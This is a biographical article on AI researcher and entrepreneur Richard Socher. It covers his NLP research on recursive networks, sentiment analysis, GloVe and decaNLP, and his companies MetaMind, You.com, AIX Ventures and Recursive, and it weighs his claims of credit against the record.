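# Richard Socher: research, companies and views on AI risk

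## Studies in Germany and neural networks for language at Stanford, to 2014

Richard Socher, born in Dresden in 1983, is a computer scientist and entrepreneur in artificial intelligence (AI). He heads Recursive, a company trying to build AI that improves itself, and You.com, which supplies web search to other software. He also manages the investment firm AIX Ventures. He became known in natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to analyse and produce human language, for papers he wrote as a doctoral student at Stanford University.

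Socher studied computational linguistics in Leipzig and then at Saarland University in Saarbrücken. TU Dresden's *Dresden AI Pioneer Richard Socher Awarded Honorary Doctorate* (2024) dates these studies to 2006 and 2008. He told Potts and Yu (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that his first degree was 80 or 90% computer science and mathematics. He enjoyed the linguistics but thought that NLP researchers in Germany defined too much by hand, and for his master's degree he moved to computer vision, where his work included medical images.

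Socher's first well-known paper was also in computer vision. At Princeton he joined Fei-Fei Li's team, which built ImageNet, a database of photographs sorted under the nouns of an electronic dictionary. The team collected candidate pictures from the web and paid online workers to check that each one matched its noun. The 2009 paper described 3.2 million images in about 5,200 categories, and the database later grew to more than 20,000. Jia Deng was the first author and Socher the third of six. ImageNet mattered most in 2012, when a neural network won its annual competition by a wide margin. Most computer vision researchers changed their methods within a couple of years.

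By then Socher had been at Stanford for three years. Biographies usually say that he worked with Christopher Manning, a leading NLP researcher, and Andrew Ng, who was applying neural networks to images. Stanford's catalogue entry for his thesis, *Recursive deep learning for natural language processing and computer vision* (2014), lists Manning as primary adviser and Ng and Percy Liang as the other advisers. Socher recalled to Potts and Yu that Manning admitted he knew nothing about neural networks and offered to learn. But Manning knew the NLP community and helped Socher win it over.

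### The trouble with features

Around 2009, a program for finding people's names in newspaper articles, for example, typically used a statistical model that worked on a list of properties of each word rather than on the raw text. A researcher chose these properties, such as whether the word started with a capital, came after "Mr" or appeared in a list of first names, and the model learned how much weight to give each one. Choosing the properties is called feature engineering, and much of it had to be redone for each new task or language.

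Socher complained to Thought Economics that the doctoral students around him wrote elegant papers on statistical models but spent most of their programming time designing the features that went into them. He told Chris Potts and Yu that feature design took almost 80% of that time, while 80 or 90% of the resulting paper was about the model. These figures are impressions from memory, not measurements. Potts, a linguist, agreed with the substance. He had found writing features by hand "dismal" because each one only roughly approximated an idea, and he couldn't tell whether the model would use it.

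A course project in 2010 led Socher in the same direction. He was trying to group events into typical storylines automatically, using a method that sorts vectors (lists of numbers) into clusters, and concluded that the result depended mainly on the quality of the input vectors. Meanwhile, computer vision researchers were feeding raw pixels to neural networks, which learned to detect edges, then corners, then whole eyes, without anyone specifying these features. One obstacle to doing the same for language was that the vision networks took a fixed number of inputs, from thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels, while sentences vary in length.

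### Recursive neural networks

Socher's answer was to build up the sentence two pieces at a time. Each word starts as a word vector, a list of numbers that stands for the word, arranged so that words used alike get similar lists. A recursive neural network combines two neighbouring vectors into one vector of the same length, which stands for the phrase, and then treats that phrase as if it were a word. It follows the grammatical tree of the sentence until a single vector is left. (The name has nothing to do with "recursive self-improvement", the aim of Socher's present company.) The rule for one step is

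p = tanh(W[a;b] + c)

Here a and b are the vectors of the two parts, and [a;b] is a followed by b. W is a table of weights, c is a list of constants, and tanh is a function that maps any number to one between −1 and 1. If the vectors have 100 entries, W has 100 rows and 200 columns.

In "not very good", the tree joins "very" to "good" first and then puts "not" in front. As a simplified example, suppose that vectors have only two entries and that the first tracks how favourable a word is. Let "good" be (0.8, 0.1), "very" (0.2, 0.5) and "not" (−1.5, 0.3). Let c be zero, and let W add the two vectors entry by entry. "Very good" becomes tanh of (1.0, 0.6), which is (0.76, 0.54). Adding "not" gives (−0.74, 0.84), and applying tanh again gives (−0.63, 0.69). The first entry is now negative, so the phrase has gone from favourable to unfavourable. A real W treats the left and right parts differently,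 so word order matters, and no single entry has such a clear meaning.

These numbers start out random or come from earlier training on plain text. A small classifier takes each phrase vector and predicts a label. The training procedure compares the prediction with the correct label and passes the error back down the tree, adjusting W, c and the word vectors. The learned vectors serve as the features. In parsing, the tree is unknown, so the network also scores how plausible each merger is and uses the scores to choose the tree while it builds the vectors. *Learning Continuous Phrase Representations and Syntactic Parsing with Recursive Neural Networks* (Socher, Manning and Ng, 2010) set out this combination, and in 2011 Socher and colleagues showed that the same kind of network could merge regions of a photograph into objects.

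When Socher described the scheme to Potts at the time, Potts doubted that one table W could serve for an entire language, because he thought noun phrases and verb phrases needed their own. Socher said it would be fine, and he was partly right, because most of the model's capacity was in its word representations. It had 40,000 words with about 100 numbers each, which makes four million adjustable numbers, compared with about 20,000 in W. But Potts's objection also had merit. Socher told Potts and Yu that he later had to make the combining step much more powerful, and that a later parsing model, which improved on the original, addressed Potts's objection.

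In his thesis abstract, Socher claimed top results with "no, or few manually designed features". The words "or few" were a fair qualification, because for many tasks his neural networks also needed a grammatical tree from a separate parser, and parsers learned from sentences that linguists had annotated by hand. Socher kept the trees partly because language seems to be built that way, and partly because he hoped NLP researchers would accept neural networks more readily if the models still included the syntax they knew. He called it "a little bit of a Trojan horse".

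Socher's early models roughly matched the best existing systems without using the features developed for them over a decade, but they did not beat those systems. NLP conferences rejected the papers, while machine learning conferences were more receptive. Socher recalls some reviewers objecting that neural networks belonged to the 1990s.

### The 2013 sentiment paper

*Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the best-known of these networks, which judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Simple methods did reasonably well by counting words, since words like "brilliant" and "dull" are strong clues, but they did poorly when one part of a sentence reversed the sentiment of another. The available data did little to help with such sentences because its labels applied only to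 whole sentences or whole reviews.

The team therefore built a new dataset from 11,855 sentences in film reviews. They ran the sentences through a parser and collected every phrase in every tree, 215,154 in total. Three online workers rated each phrase by itself, using a slider with 25 positions from very negative to very positive. Because "good", "very good" and "not very good" each have their own label, a network trained on this data can learn where the sentiment reverses as words are combined.

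They also changed the combining rule. In the plain network the two parts interact only through the squashing function, which is a weak way for one word to change the effect of another. The toy example shows the difficulty. If "bad" is (−0.8, 0.1), then "not bad" has a first entry of tanh(−2.3), or −0.98, and comes out worse than "bad". The new network added a tensor layer, a stack of weight tables V with one table for each entry i of the result:

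pᵢ = tanh([a;b]ᵀ Vᵢ [a;b] + (W[a;b])ᵢ)

The first term multiplies every number in the two input vectors by every other and gives each product its own weight. In the toy example, if the product of the two first entries has a weight of 2, it adds 2 × (−1.5) × (−0.8) = 2.4 to the total for "not bad". The total is then 0.1, which is slightly positive, as the phrase roughly is in English.

The tensor network classified whole sentences as positive or negative with 85.4% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the best earlier systems. Part of this gain came from the new labels, which also improved other methods. A much simpler method that counts single words and adjacent pairs reached 83.1% when trained on the same data, slightly better than the plain recursive network at 82.4%. More than half of the improvement over earlier work therefore did not require a neural network. The tensor layer helped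 more on hard cases. In a small test on positive sentences with a negation added, the tensor network correctly reversed the judgement 71.4% of the time, against 33.3% for the plain network and 19.0% for the counting method. The networks also learned that what follows a "but" usually settles the sentiment of the sentence, according to the notice for a talk Socher gave at Princeton University (2014).

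### GloVe and the quarrel with word2vec

The quality of the word vectors a recursive network starts from limits how well it can perform. Socher's last major project as a student was GloVe (2014), short for "global vectors", which learns word vectors only from counts of how often words occur near each other in a large body of text.

GloVe is based on the idea that ratios of word co-occurrence counts capture meaning better than the counts themselves. In the paper's example, "solid" appears near "ice" about 8.9 times as often as near "steam", adjusted for how common "ice" and "steam" are. For "gas" the ratio is 0.085. The ratio is closer to 1 for "water" (1.36), which is related to both, and "fashion" (0.96), which is related to neither. Ratios far from 1 therefore identify words that distinguish ice from steam.

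To get this into vectors, one wants the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam", multiplied by the vector for a third word, to give the logarithm of the ratio. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so it is enough if each pair of vectors, multiplied together, reproduces the logarithm of that pair's count, up to a constant for each word. Training therefore minimises

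J = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ·w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

where Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word j occurs near word i (nearer neighbours count for more), wᵢ and w̃ⱼ are the vectors for the word and its neighbour, and the b's are the constants. This is ordinary least-squares fitting with a weight f on each pair. The weight rises with the count and stops rising at 100, so that chance meetings of rare words matter little and pairs like "of the" do not swamp everything else. Pairs that never occur drop out.

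GloVe's rival was word2vec, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues at Google had released the year before. Word2vec adjusts its vectors at each word of the text, pulling together words that occur near each other and pushing apart random pairs. Both methods were usually tested on analogies, such as whether subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result nearest to "queen". The GloVe team reported 75% accuracy on such a test and wrote that, for the same text, vocabulary and training time, GloVe "consistently outperforms word2vec".

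Other researchers objected almost at once that the comparison was unfair. GloVe had made many passes over its counts, while word2vec had made only one pass over the text. The GloVe team had lengthened word2vec's training by adding more random pairs, which is not obviously a good substitute for more passes. GloVe also added together the two vectors it learns for each word, which can improve scores and works for word2vec as well. In *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015), Levy, Goldberg and Dagan tuned GloVe, word2vec's main method and two older counting methods over the same range of settings. Most differences between the methods became small or disappeared, and changing a single setting often improved results more than switching to a better algorithm. Word2vec's method outperformed GloVe "in every task", according to the paper as quoted in lecture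 slides from the University of Illinois.

Word2vec and GloVe are mathematically similar, so there is reason to expect a near-tie. Levy and colleagues explain that word2vec, like GloVe, in effect fits vectors to a table of co-occurrence statistics, and that the two tables are almost the same when GloVe's constants are fixed in a certain way.

In a smaller test by the software firm RaRe Technologies, word2vec scored 68.3% on analogies and GloVe scored 67.1%, though GloVe needed half the time and fifteen times the memory. This result is less useful because a reader who had written his own version of GloVe got 75% on a similar text, and traced the gap to a shortcut in the code the firm had used. The controlled study is more reliable, and it does not support the claim that GloVe was better. GloVe remained a good method with a clear derivation, and a great many people used its ready-made vectors.

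Transformer models have since replaced both GloVe and the recursive networks. A transformer, a design introduced in 2017, processes all the words of a passage together and learns how they relate to each other. It needs no grammatical tree, and it gives a word a different vector in each sentence, whereas GloVe has one vector for "bank" in every context. BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018, scored 94.9% on the positive-or-negative task from the sentiment paper. The paper's labelled sentences had by then become a standard test, and they have stayed in use much longer than the network they were made for.

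### Who brought neural networks into NLP?

On his website, Socher describes himself as "widely recognized as having brought neural networks into the field" of NLP and as the inventor of the most widely used word vectors. He also claims credit for contextual vectors and prompt engineering, which belong to his years in industry. The claim about neural networks is wrong if taken literally. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural network that learned word vectors while learning to predict the next word. In 2008 Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston trained one network for several standard NLP tasks, with learned word vectors and very little feature engineering. Socher has acknowledged earlier work, telling Potts and Yu that the 2008 paper was the only earlier one in the area that inspired him and had real results. He also said that he had "somewhat embarrassingly" reinvented recursive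 networks, and found after two weeks of excitement that researchers had tried them in the 1980s on grammars of about ten words.

The claim about word vectors is also overstated. GloVe is by Jeffrey Pennington, Socher and Manning, in that order, according to the Stanford NLP Group's list of its papers, *Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing*. In computer science, the first author has normally done the largest share of the work. Word2vec also came before GloVe.

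The same list does show that Socher was the first author of nearly all the group's early papers on recursive networks, from 2010 on. He took an idea that had worked only on toy grammars and made it work on real sentences, and he kept at it when it was unfashionable. In 2012 Socher, Bengio and Manning gave a tutorial, *Deep Learning for NLP (without Magic)*, at the main NLP conference, and Socher later started a Stanford course on the subject. His memory that almost no other doctoral student would join him before 2014 slightly overstates his isolation, since Danqi Chen and Thang Luong both published with him in 2013. TU Dresden calls him "one of the first" to study language with neural networks and deep learning, which is about right.

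### Prizes

Socher's dissertation won Stanford's award for the best computer science thesis of 2014. His paper with Cliff Lin, Ng and Manning on parsing both photographs and sentences with one kind of network won the Distinguished Application Paper Award, a prize for applied work, at the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Socher lists the prize as the "best paper award", but the Stanford NLP Group, a 2014 notice from Princeton University and a later biography, O'Reilly's *Richard Socher*, all give the full name.

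Two of Socher's papers have won awards for work that remains influential after ten years. The 2009 ImageNet paper, which he wrote with five co-authors, won the Longuet-Higgins Prize from the computer vision community. The sentiment paper, which has seven authors including Socher and Potts, won the Association for Computational Linguistics' test-of-time award in 2023.

TU Dresden's Faculty of Computer Science awarded Socher an honorary doctorate on 26 April 2024. According to the university's archive entry, *Socher, Richard*, the award was for his work on language processing with neural networks and its practical use in "socially relevant areas". At the ceremony, the dean also thanked him for what he had done for computer science teaching in the city, where he helped set up a student innovation centre at his old school.

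## MetaMind and Salesforce, 2014 to 2020

Socher started his first company, MetaMind, around the time he finished his doctorate. He told Potts and Yu that he founded it in 2014, though the date in Future, a magazine from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, is 2013. MetaMind launched publicly in December 2014 with a reported $8 million from Khosla Ventures and Marc Benioff, head of the business software company Salesforce.

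At the time, anyone who wanted to use a neural network had to program most of it from scratch. MetaMind's customers could drag a set of pictures or documents into a web browser. The service trained a network to classify them, analysed its errors and gave the customer three lines of code for running it. Socher later decided that this was too much for one product. Companies with an AI specialist wanted that person to build the model, and preferred to buy help only with dull tasks such as labelling data or tracking experiments. Other start-ups did well by selling just one of these services.

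MetaMind also built models for individual customers, including one that read head scans. Hospitals short of radiologists at night sent their scans to an outside firm and rated the urgency of each one. MetaMind's network looked for bleeding inside the skull, which can kill within minutes, and moved scans that appeared to show it to the front of the queue. Socher told Potts and Yu that this saved about two dozen lives a week. He was counting patients whose scans arrived with a low urgency rating but who had emergency surgery after the network flagged them and a doctor agreed. Some of them would presumably have survived the wait, so the true number was probably lower. The firm would not pay for the system because a radiologist still had to read every scan for other problems, and it did not think it could charge hospitals extra. MetaMind shut the system down.

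Salesforce bought MetaMind in April 2016. Socher later told Future that each of the things MetaMind built had since become a company of its own, worth more than MetaMind ever was.

### Chief scientist

Socher became chief scientist of Salesforce and led its research group. His job included helping with Einstein, Salesforce's brand name for the AI features it sold. He told Future that this work had limits a start-up does not face. Customers owned the data they stored with Salesforce, so the company could not simply train a model on all of it. The features also had to be cheap to run, and customers had to be able to build their own classifiers, a problem MetaMind had faced on a smaller scale.

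The group also published papers separately, most of them on general questions about language rather than anything in Einstein. Socher thought a large company can look four or five years ahead.

He was also an adjunct professor at Stanford, according to Trusted Insight's *The real danger of AI is human bias, not evil robots* (2018). After Socher had taught his course on neural networks for language for two years, Manning told him that every leading model was now neural and suggested they teach NLP together. Socher taught the course alone for a year while Manning was on sabbatical, and then became too busy to continue. The World Economic Forum has also selected him for its Young Global Leaders programme, which is for people under 40.

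### Language tasks as questions

By the mid-2010s, neural networks had removed much of the need for feature engineering, but researchers now spent their time designing a different network for each task. Socher told Thought Economics that the field relied on "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the usual method of training a network. He wanted one model that would keep improving as people gave it more tasks, which required all the tasks to have the same form.

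At MetaMind, Kumar, Ondruska and colleagues (2015), in *Ask Me Anything*, proposed that most language tasks could be questions about a text. Translation becomes "What is the translation into French?" and sentiment analysis becomes "What is the sentiment?" Their dynamic memory network turns the question into a vector, turns each sentence of the text into another, and then goes through the sentences several times. On each pass it gives every sentence a gate g, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how relevant the sentence looks, given the question and what the network has found so far. It then updates a running state h:

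hₜ = g · GRU(cₜ, hₜ₋₁) + (1 − g) · hₜ₋₁

Here cₜ is the vector of the current sentence, and GRU is a standard network component that merges new input into an existing state. The state stays the same if g is 0, and the GRU's output replaces it if g is 1. The state at the end of each pass updates the memory, which changes the gates on the next pass.

If the question is "Where is the football?" and the story includes the sentence "John put down the football", the network should pick out that sentence on the first pass. John's location becomes relevant only after that, so the network needs a second pass to find where he was. On questions that required three facts, the network got none right with one pass, 64.7% with up to three and 95.2% with up to five.

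The network also reached 88.6% accuracy on the film-review sentences from Socher's 2013 sentiment paper without using a grammatical tree, compared with 85.4% for that paper's recursive network. Kumar and colleagues still trained a separate copy for each task, though the design stayed mostly the same. The stories about John and the football were also artificial, and the training data marked which sentences mattered. In *Dynamic Memory Networks for Visual and Textual Question Answering*, Xiong, Merity and Socher (2016) got good results on such stories without the marks and extended the method to questions about images.

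### Contextual vectors

These networks still started from GloVe's fixed word vectors. At Salesforce, McCann, Bradbury and colleagues used a translation model to produce contextual vectors, called CoVe, which change with the sentence (*Learned in Translation*, 2017).

The idea came from computer vision, where researchers trained a network on ImageNet and then reused most of it for other tasks. The Salesforce team thought translation could serve the same purpose for language, because it requires preserving the meaning of a whole sentence and there is plenty of translated text to train on. They trained a network to translate English into German. Its first half processed the GloVe vectors of an English sentence in both directions and produced, for each word, 600 numbers that depended on the surrounding words. The team discarded the half that produced German and, for each new task, attached the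 600 numbers to the word's 300 GloVe numbers.

This raised accuracy on film reviews from 88.4% to 91.1%, and the score on a question-answering test from 76.0 to 79.5. Accuracy in judging whether one sentence follows from another rose only from 87.7% to 87.9%. More translation data generally helped. With an encoder trained on 30,000 picture captions instead of seven million sentence pairs, the question-answering score was 76.5, hardly better than with GloVe alone.

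Contextual vectors became standard in 2018 with ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and then BERT. Both learned by predicting missing or upcoming words, which is called language modelling. Socher told Potts and Yu that ELMo's creators "just took that idea from CoVe" and replaced translation with language modelling. The ELMo paper cites CoVe, but Socher's account leaves out that Matthew Peters, its first author, had already used contextual vectors from language models in a paper of April 2017, a few months before CoVe. The switch to language modelling was also important because a language model can learn from any text, without the paired sentences that translation requires. CoVe, whose first author was Bryan McCann, was one of the first methods for producing contextual vectors.

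### Ten tasks, one model

*The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the single model a year later. It was trained on decaNLP, a collection of ten existing datasets with every example rewritten as a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the question is "What is the translation from English to German?", the context is an English sentence and the answer is the German one. For sentiment, the context is a sentence from a film review, the question asks whether the review is negative or positive, and the answer is one of those two words. The network had no task-specific parts, so the model had to infer the task from the question and the context.

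It wrote its answer one word at a time. Each word could come from a fixed vocabulary, from the context or from the question, and the probability of a word w was

p(w) = γ · V(w) + (1 − γ) · [λ · C(w) + (1 − λ) · Q(w)]

V, C and Q are the probabilities of w from the vocabulary, the context and the question. The network computes new values of γ and λ, both between 0 and 1, for each word. In the sentiment task, it learned to copy from the question, which contains both "positive" and "negative". If γ and λ are both 0.1 and Q is 0.9 for "positive", its overall probability is at least 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

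The team compared this joint model with ten copies of the same network, each trained on one task. The joint model's scores below are from its best training schedule, which started with question answering alone and then added the other nine tasks. All scores run from 0 to 100, but the measures differ between tasks.

| Task | Trained on one task | Trained on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 75.5 | 74.3 |
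| English-to-German translation | 25.5 | 13.7 |
| Summarisation | 24.0 | 24.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.8 | 69.2 |
| Sentiment | 88.1 | 86.4 |
| Who did what to whom | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| Relations between people and things | 15.6 | 34.7 |
| Restaurant-booking dialogue | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| Turning questions into database queries | 72.6 | 58.7 |
| What a pronoun refers to | 52.4 | 48.4 |
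| Sum | 586.1 | 571.7 |

McCann and colleagues wrote that the joint model did "nearly as well or better" on each task. This is fair for most of them, but the translation score fell by almost half and database queries got much worse. The joint model's total score is close to that of the ten separate networks only because its score for relations more than doubled. The relations test used kinds of relation that were missing from the training data, so practice on other tasks seems to have helped with unfamiliar questions. Together, the separate networks had ten times as many parameters as the joint model.

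The joint model could handle tasks slightly different from those it was trained on. It classified Amazon and Yelp reviews with 82.1% and 80.8% accuracy, although its sentiment training had used only film reviews. When the team replaced "positive" and "negative" in the question with "happy" and "angry", it copied the new words with only a small loss of accuracy. It needed more training for something as different as translation into Czech.

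ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, rejected the paper. Socher told Thought Economics that the reviewers found it overcrowded and thought it silly to try to unify NLP. He told Potts and Yu that multitask papers are hard to publish because a reviewer who cares about one task sees only that the model is not the best at it. Judging by the table, the model was often not the best at individual tasks.

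OpenAI's researchers cited decaNLP in their 2019 paper on GPT-2, a model trained only to predict the next word, for the point that language is "a flexible way to specify tasks, inputs, and outputs". They went further and argued, in a passage quoted in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*, that a language model could in principle learn decaNLP's tasks without anyone marking which words were the answers. Socher also considered language modelling general enough for this, and in slides for a 2019 Stanford lecture he listed it with question answering and dialogue as three equivalent "supertasks".

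Salesforce might have built a model like GPT-2 first. Socher told Potts and Yu that he and his colleague Stephen Merity had the most accurate language models for several years before GPT-2, and that he suggested making a much larger one to see what it could write. Merity preferred inventing new models to doing the engineering, and Socher was not convinced enough to insist.

### The prompt engineering claim

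You.com, the company Socher founded next, calls him the inventor of prompt engineering. Its article *How Richard Socher, Inventor of Prompt Engineering, Built a $1.5B AI Search* (2026) bases the claim on decaNLP.

People who use a chatbot today describe a task in words, add a text if they need to, and expect the same model to handle whatever they ask. In decaNLP, the task was also part of the input. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) uses the word "prompt" for decaNLP's sentiment question.

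However, prompt engineering usually means trying different wordings to get better results from an existing model. The decaNLP team wrote a question for a task such as translation and then trained the model on nearly 200,000 examples of that task with the correct answers. The model could translate into German when asked because it had been trained to do so. The "happy" and "angry" test changed the wording only to see how much variation the model could handle. Prompt engineering became common only with GPT-3 in 2020, which could attempt many new tasks from a description or a few examples in the prompt.

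decaNLP looks more like an early form of instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2022), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, did this with more than 60 datasets and found that the model became substantially better at tasks it had not seen. Their model had first learned from a huge amount of general text, which decaNLP's had not, and this is probably why it could go so much further.

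decaNLP had predecessors as well. Google had already built a translation system in which a marker in the input told a single model which language to produce, and other researchers had turned two of decaNLP's ten tasks into questions before the Salesforce team used them.

The decaNLP paper was also a joint effort. McCann, who later co-founded You.com with Socher, was the first author, followed by Nitish Shirish Keskar, Caiming Xiong and Socher, who was listed last as head of the group. Ankit Kumar was the first author of *Ask Me Anything*. Socher is the only person who worked on both papers, and the aim of building a single model that performs tasks described in words seems to have been his. He can reasonably claim to have pursued that aim before most of the field, but not to have invented prompt engineering.

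### Controlled text, proteins and taxes

The group eventually trained a large language model, CTRL (2019). It learned from texts labelled with control codes for their source or subject, so a user could put a code such as "Horror" or "Reviews" in front of a prompt to get that kind of writing. In *A Brief History of Prompt*, Muktadir (2023) counts control codes among the significant steps towards prompting in 2018 and 2019.

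Socher told Future that proteins and economics were two exciting new areas for AI, and his group worked on both. ProGen (2020) applied language modelling to proteins, treating the amino acids in a protein like the words in a sentence. Socher told Potts and Yu that laboratories later made some of the proteins it designed, and that enzymes about 40% different from anything in nature still worked and killed bacteria. In the AI Economist (2020), simulated people gathered materials, built houses and traded, while a second AI learned to set their taxes. The team reported that these taxes balanced equality and productivity better than standard tax formulas did, though only in the simulation, where the people were much simpler than real taxpayers. Socher left Salesforce in July 2020.

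## You.com, AIX Ventures and Recursive, 2020 to 2026

Socher started You.com in 2020 with Bryan McCann, the first author of the CoVe and decaNLP papers, who became its chief technology officer. It opened in November 2021 as a search engine for the general public, with $20 million in funding. Users could scroll its results sideways as well as down, and one section was only for finding open-source code, according to SiliconANGLE's *You.com raises $100M to help developers build AI applications* (2025).

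Socher told Thought Economics that people now had too much information rather than too little, and that he wanted language models to summarise search results for them. You.com, which had no advertisements, put an AI-written summary above the links. Users scrolled past it and asked for the site to look more like Google, with bluer and more prominent links. When the company asked why they had skipped the summary, they said they had assumed it was an advertisement, because Google puts advertisements at the top of the page.

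In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, You.com added a chatbot called YouChat. It searched the web and linked to its sources, which ChatGPT could not yet do. You.com eventually dropped the traditional results page and put the language model first, so that users "just could not avoid" it. But Socher concedes that ChatGPT had already won the public's attention.

The confusion with advertisements explains why one page design failed, but not why You.com lost the consumer market. Competition in AI search was also growing, from Google and from rivals such as Perplexity, according to PYMNTS's *You.com Valued at $1.5 Billion Amid Shift From AI Search*. Socher told Thought Economics that another reason was that other companies had less accurate technology but marketed it harder, and he allowed that this may have been the better choice for consumers.

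### Was You.com first?

On 7 December 2022, about two weeks before You.com's YouChat, Perplexity launched a service that wrote answers from search results and cited its sources. Thought Economics nonetheless calls You.com the first platform to put a large language model directly into a search engine, and Socher agreed that "we're the first". Google had used BERT to interpret search queries since 2019, but BERT does not write answers, so the claim has to be about models that do.

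The summaries that users mistook for advertisements might strengthen Socher's case if they came earlier. But according to You.com's own history, in Socher and McCann (2025), *You.com Raises $100M Series C at a $1.5 Billion Valuation*, the company started connecting language models to live web data in December 2022. You.com seems to have been the first established search engine to add a general chatbot, before Microsoft's Bing in February 2023 and Google later that year. That was a real achievement for a small company, though narrower than the usual claim.

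In September 2023, TIME included Socher in its first TIME100 AI list of influential people in the field. The World Economic Forum chose You.com as a Technology Pioneer in 2024.

### Selling search to other companies

You.com's current business grew out of the chatbot. According to Socher and McCann, other companies wanted their own language models to have current information and asked You.com to provide it. The company began selling search APIs, which let other software search the web. AI needs a different kind of search from people, because an AI agent can read thousands of long extracts, while a person gets ten links with a line or two of text under each.

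You.com had set out to be a search engine like DuckDuckGo. It began moving away from consumers in 2024, according to PYMNTS. By September 2025 it was handling more than a billion API queries a month. DuckDuckGo was one of its customers.

Investors put in another $25 million in 2022 and $50 million in 2024. In September 2025 the media and car-services company Cox Enterprises led a $100 million round that valued You.com at $1.5 billion. Two months later, Shopifreaks' *You.com CEO Richard Socher Plans $1 Billion AI Research Lab* (2025) put You.com's annualised revenue at more than $50 million, which makes the valuation up to 30 times revenue.

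Socher and McCann wrote that You.com had "nearly eliminated hallucinations", or false statements by language models, and that its search was faster and more accurate than Google's and Bing's APIs. The comparison comes from You.com's own benchmarks. The claim about hallucinations is hard to accept as worded, because a search service can give a model better evidence but the model can still misread it.

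In March 2026 McCann stepped down as chief technology officer. Socher said in *Welcoming Saahil Jain as Next You.com CTO* (2026) that Jain, one of the company's first employees, would succeed McCann, who would stay on the board and advise the company. McCann joined Anthropic, according to Shopifreaks' *You.com co-founder and CTO Bryan McCann leaves to join Anthropic* (2026). You.com has since also begun selling access to running AI models, under the slogan *Search and inference for AI*.

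### AIX Ventures

Socher also invests in other people's AI companies. He had done so for years with his own money, and in 2019 he took part in a funding round for Hugging Face, now the main platform for sharing AI models. According to his AIX Ventures profile, he has made more than 30 such investments in start-ups.

Socher co-founded AIX Ventures, which invests in young AI companies. Several of its partners are AI specialists, which should help the firm judge a company's technology before that company has any sales. They have included Christopher Manning, Socher's thesis adviser; Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher at Berkeley; and Anthony Goldbloom, who co-founded Kaggle, a site for data science competitions.

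### Recursive

Socher describes his newest company as a continuation of his work on replacing feature engineering and task-specific networks. People still do much of the planning, training and improving of today's general models. Socher told Thought Economics that handing this work to AI is the next "and maybe last" step needed to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at most intellectual work. He would do this through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improved system is better at making the next improvement.

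Accounts differ on whether Recursive dates from 2025 or 2026. In November 2025 Socher was seeking about $1 billion to launch a laboratory with Tim Shi, a former OpenAI researcher, and others. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reported that he said "I've started a company" in mid-January 2026. In May, The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) gave the company's age as four months, which suggests it was founded in January. SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) also says he founded it in 2026. Socher probably planned the company and sought money for it in 2025, then founded it around the start of 2026.

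He has seven co-founders. Besides Shi, they are:

- Yuandong Tian, who led research on reasoning and reinforcement learning at Meta
- Tim Rocktäschel, a professor at University College London who also worked at Google DeepMind
- Alexey Dosovitskiy, an author of the 2020 paper that brought transformers into mainstream computer vision
- Josh Tobin, formerly of OpenAI
- Caiming Xiong, Socher's co-author on decaNLP
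- Jeff Clune, known for work on open-ended algorithms, which keep producing new solutions rather than stopping at one goal

Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, is an adviser.

The company announced itself on 13 May 2026 with $650 million in funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was one of the two lead investors through its venture firm GV, and the other was Greycroft. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also took part. Recursive then had about 25 employees, in San Francisco and London. (Ricursive Intelligence, spelled with an "i", is a different start-up that uses AI to design chips.)

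In July, Amazon (2026) announced that Recursive would run its research system on Amazon Web Services under a multi-year, $410 million agreement. The amount is nearly two thirds of what Recursive had raised in May. Recursive is trying to replace researchers with automated experiments, which requires a great many chips and relatively few people.

The Next Web reported that Recursive planned to publicly launch a "Level 1" autonomous training system by mid-2026. In June the company released research results and some of the code its system had produced, which are useful to other researchers but are not a product. The July agreement was also about Recursive's own research. In January Socher estimated that his larger goal, a first version of self-improving superintelligence, would take one to three years, according to The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week*.

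### Two companies and a fund

Socher runs You.com, Recursive and AIX Ventures at the same time. When he started raising money for Recursive, he said he would keep running You.com. He told Thought Economics that You.com "never quite had the funding" to build the most advanced models, which helps explain why he wanted a second company.

The Innovator describes the two companies as separate and independent, with You.com selling a product now and Recursive pursuing long-term research, but in practice they overlap. At a conference in July 2026, Socher called his work on automated research a joint effort by people at Recursive, You.com and "even some folks at AIX Ventures" (Socher, 2026, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*). He also described web search for AI, You.com's main product, as one of the tools for building superintelligence.

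Sharing people and tools may help both companies, but they have different lead investors. Cox has an interest in how much time Socher spends on You.com, and GV and Greycroft have an interest in who owns the results of the joint work. AIX creates another possible conflict, because the start-ups it considers funding may compete with one of Socher's companies or want to sell to it.

### How the research system works

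Recursive described its system in a post with the same title as the talk, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), dated 11 June. Given a target such as a faster program, the system works in a loop:

1. It proposes a change.
2. It writes the code for the change.
3. It runs an experiment.
4. It checks whether the improvement is real.
5. It uses the result to choose the next experiment.

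Many such lines of research run at once over long periods. The system keeps useful information from earlier experiments and can combine changes that worked separately.

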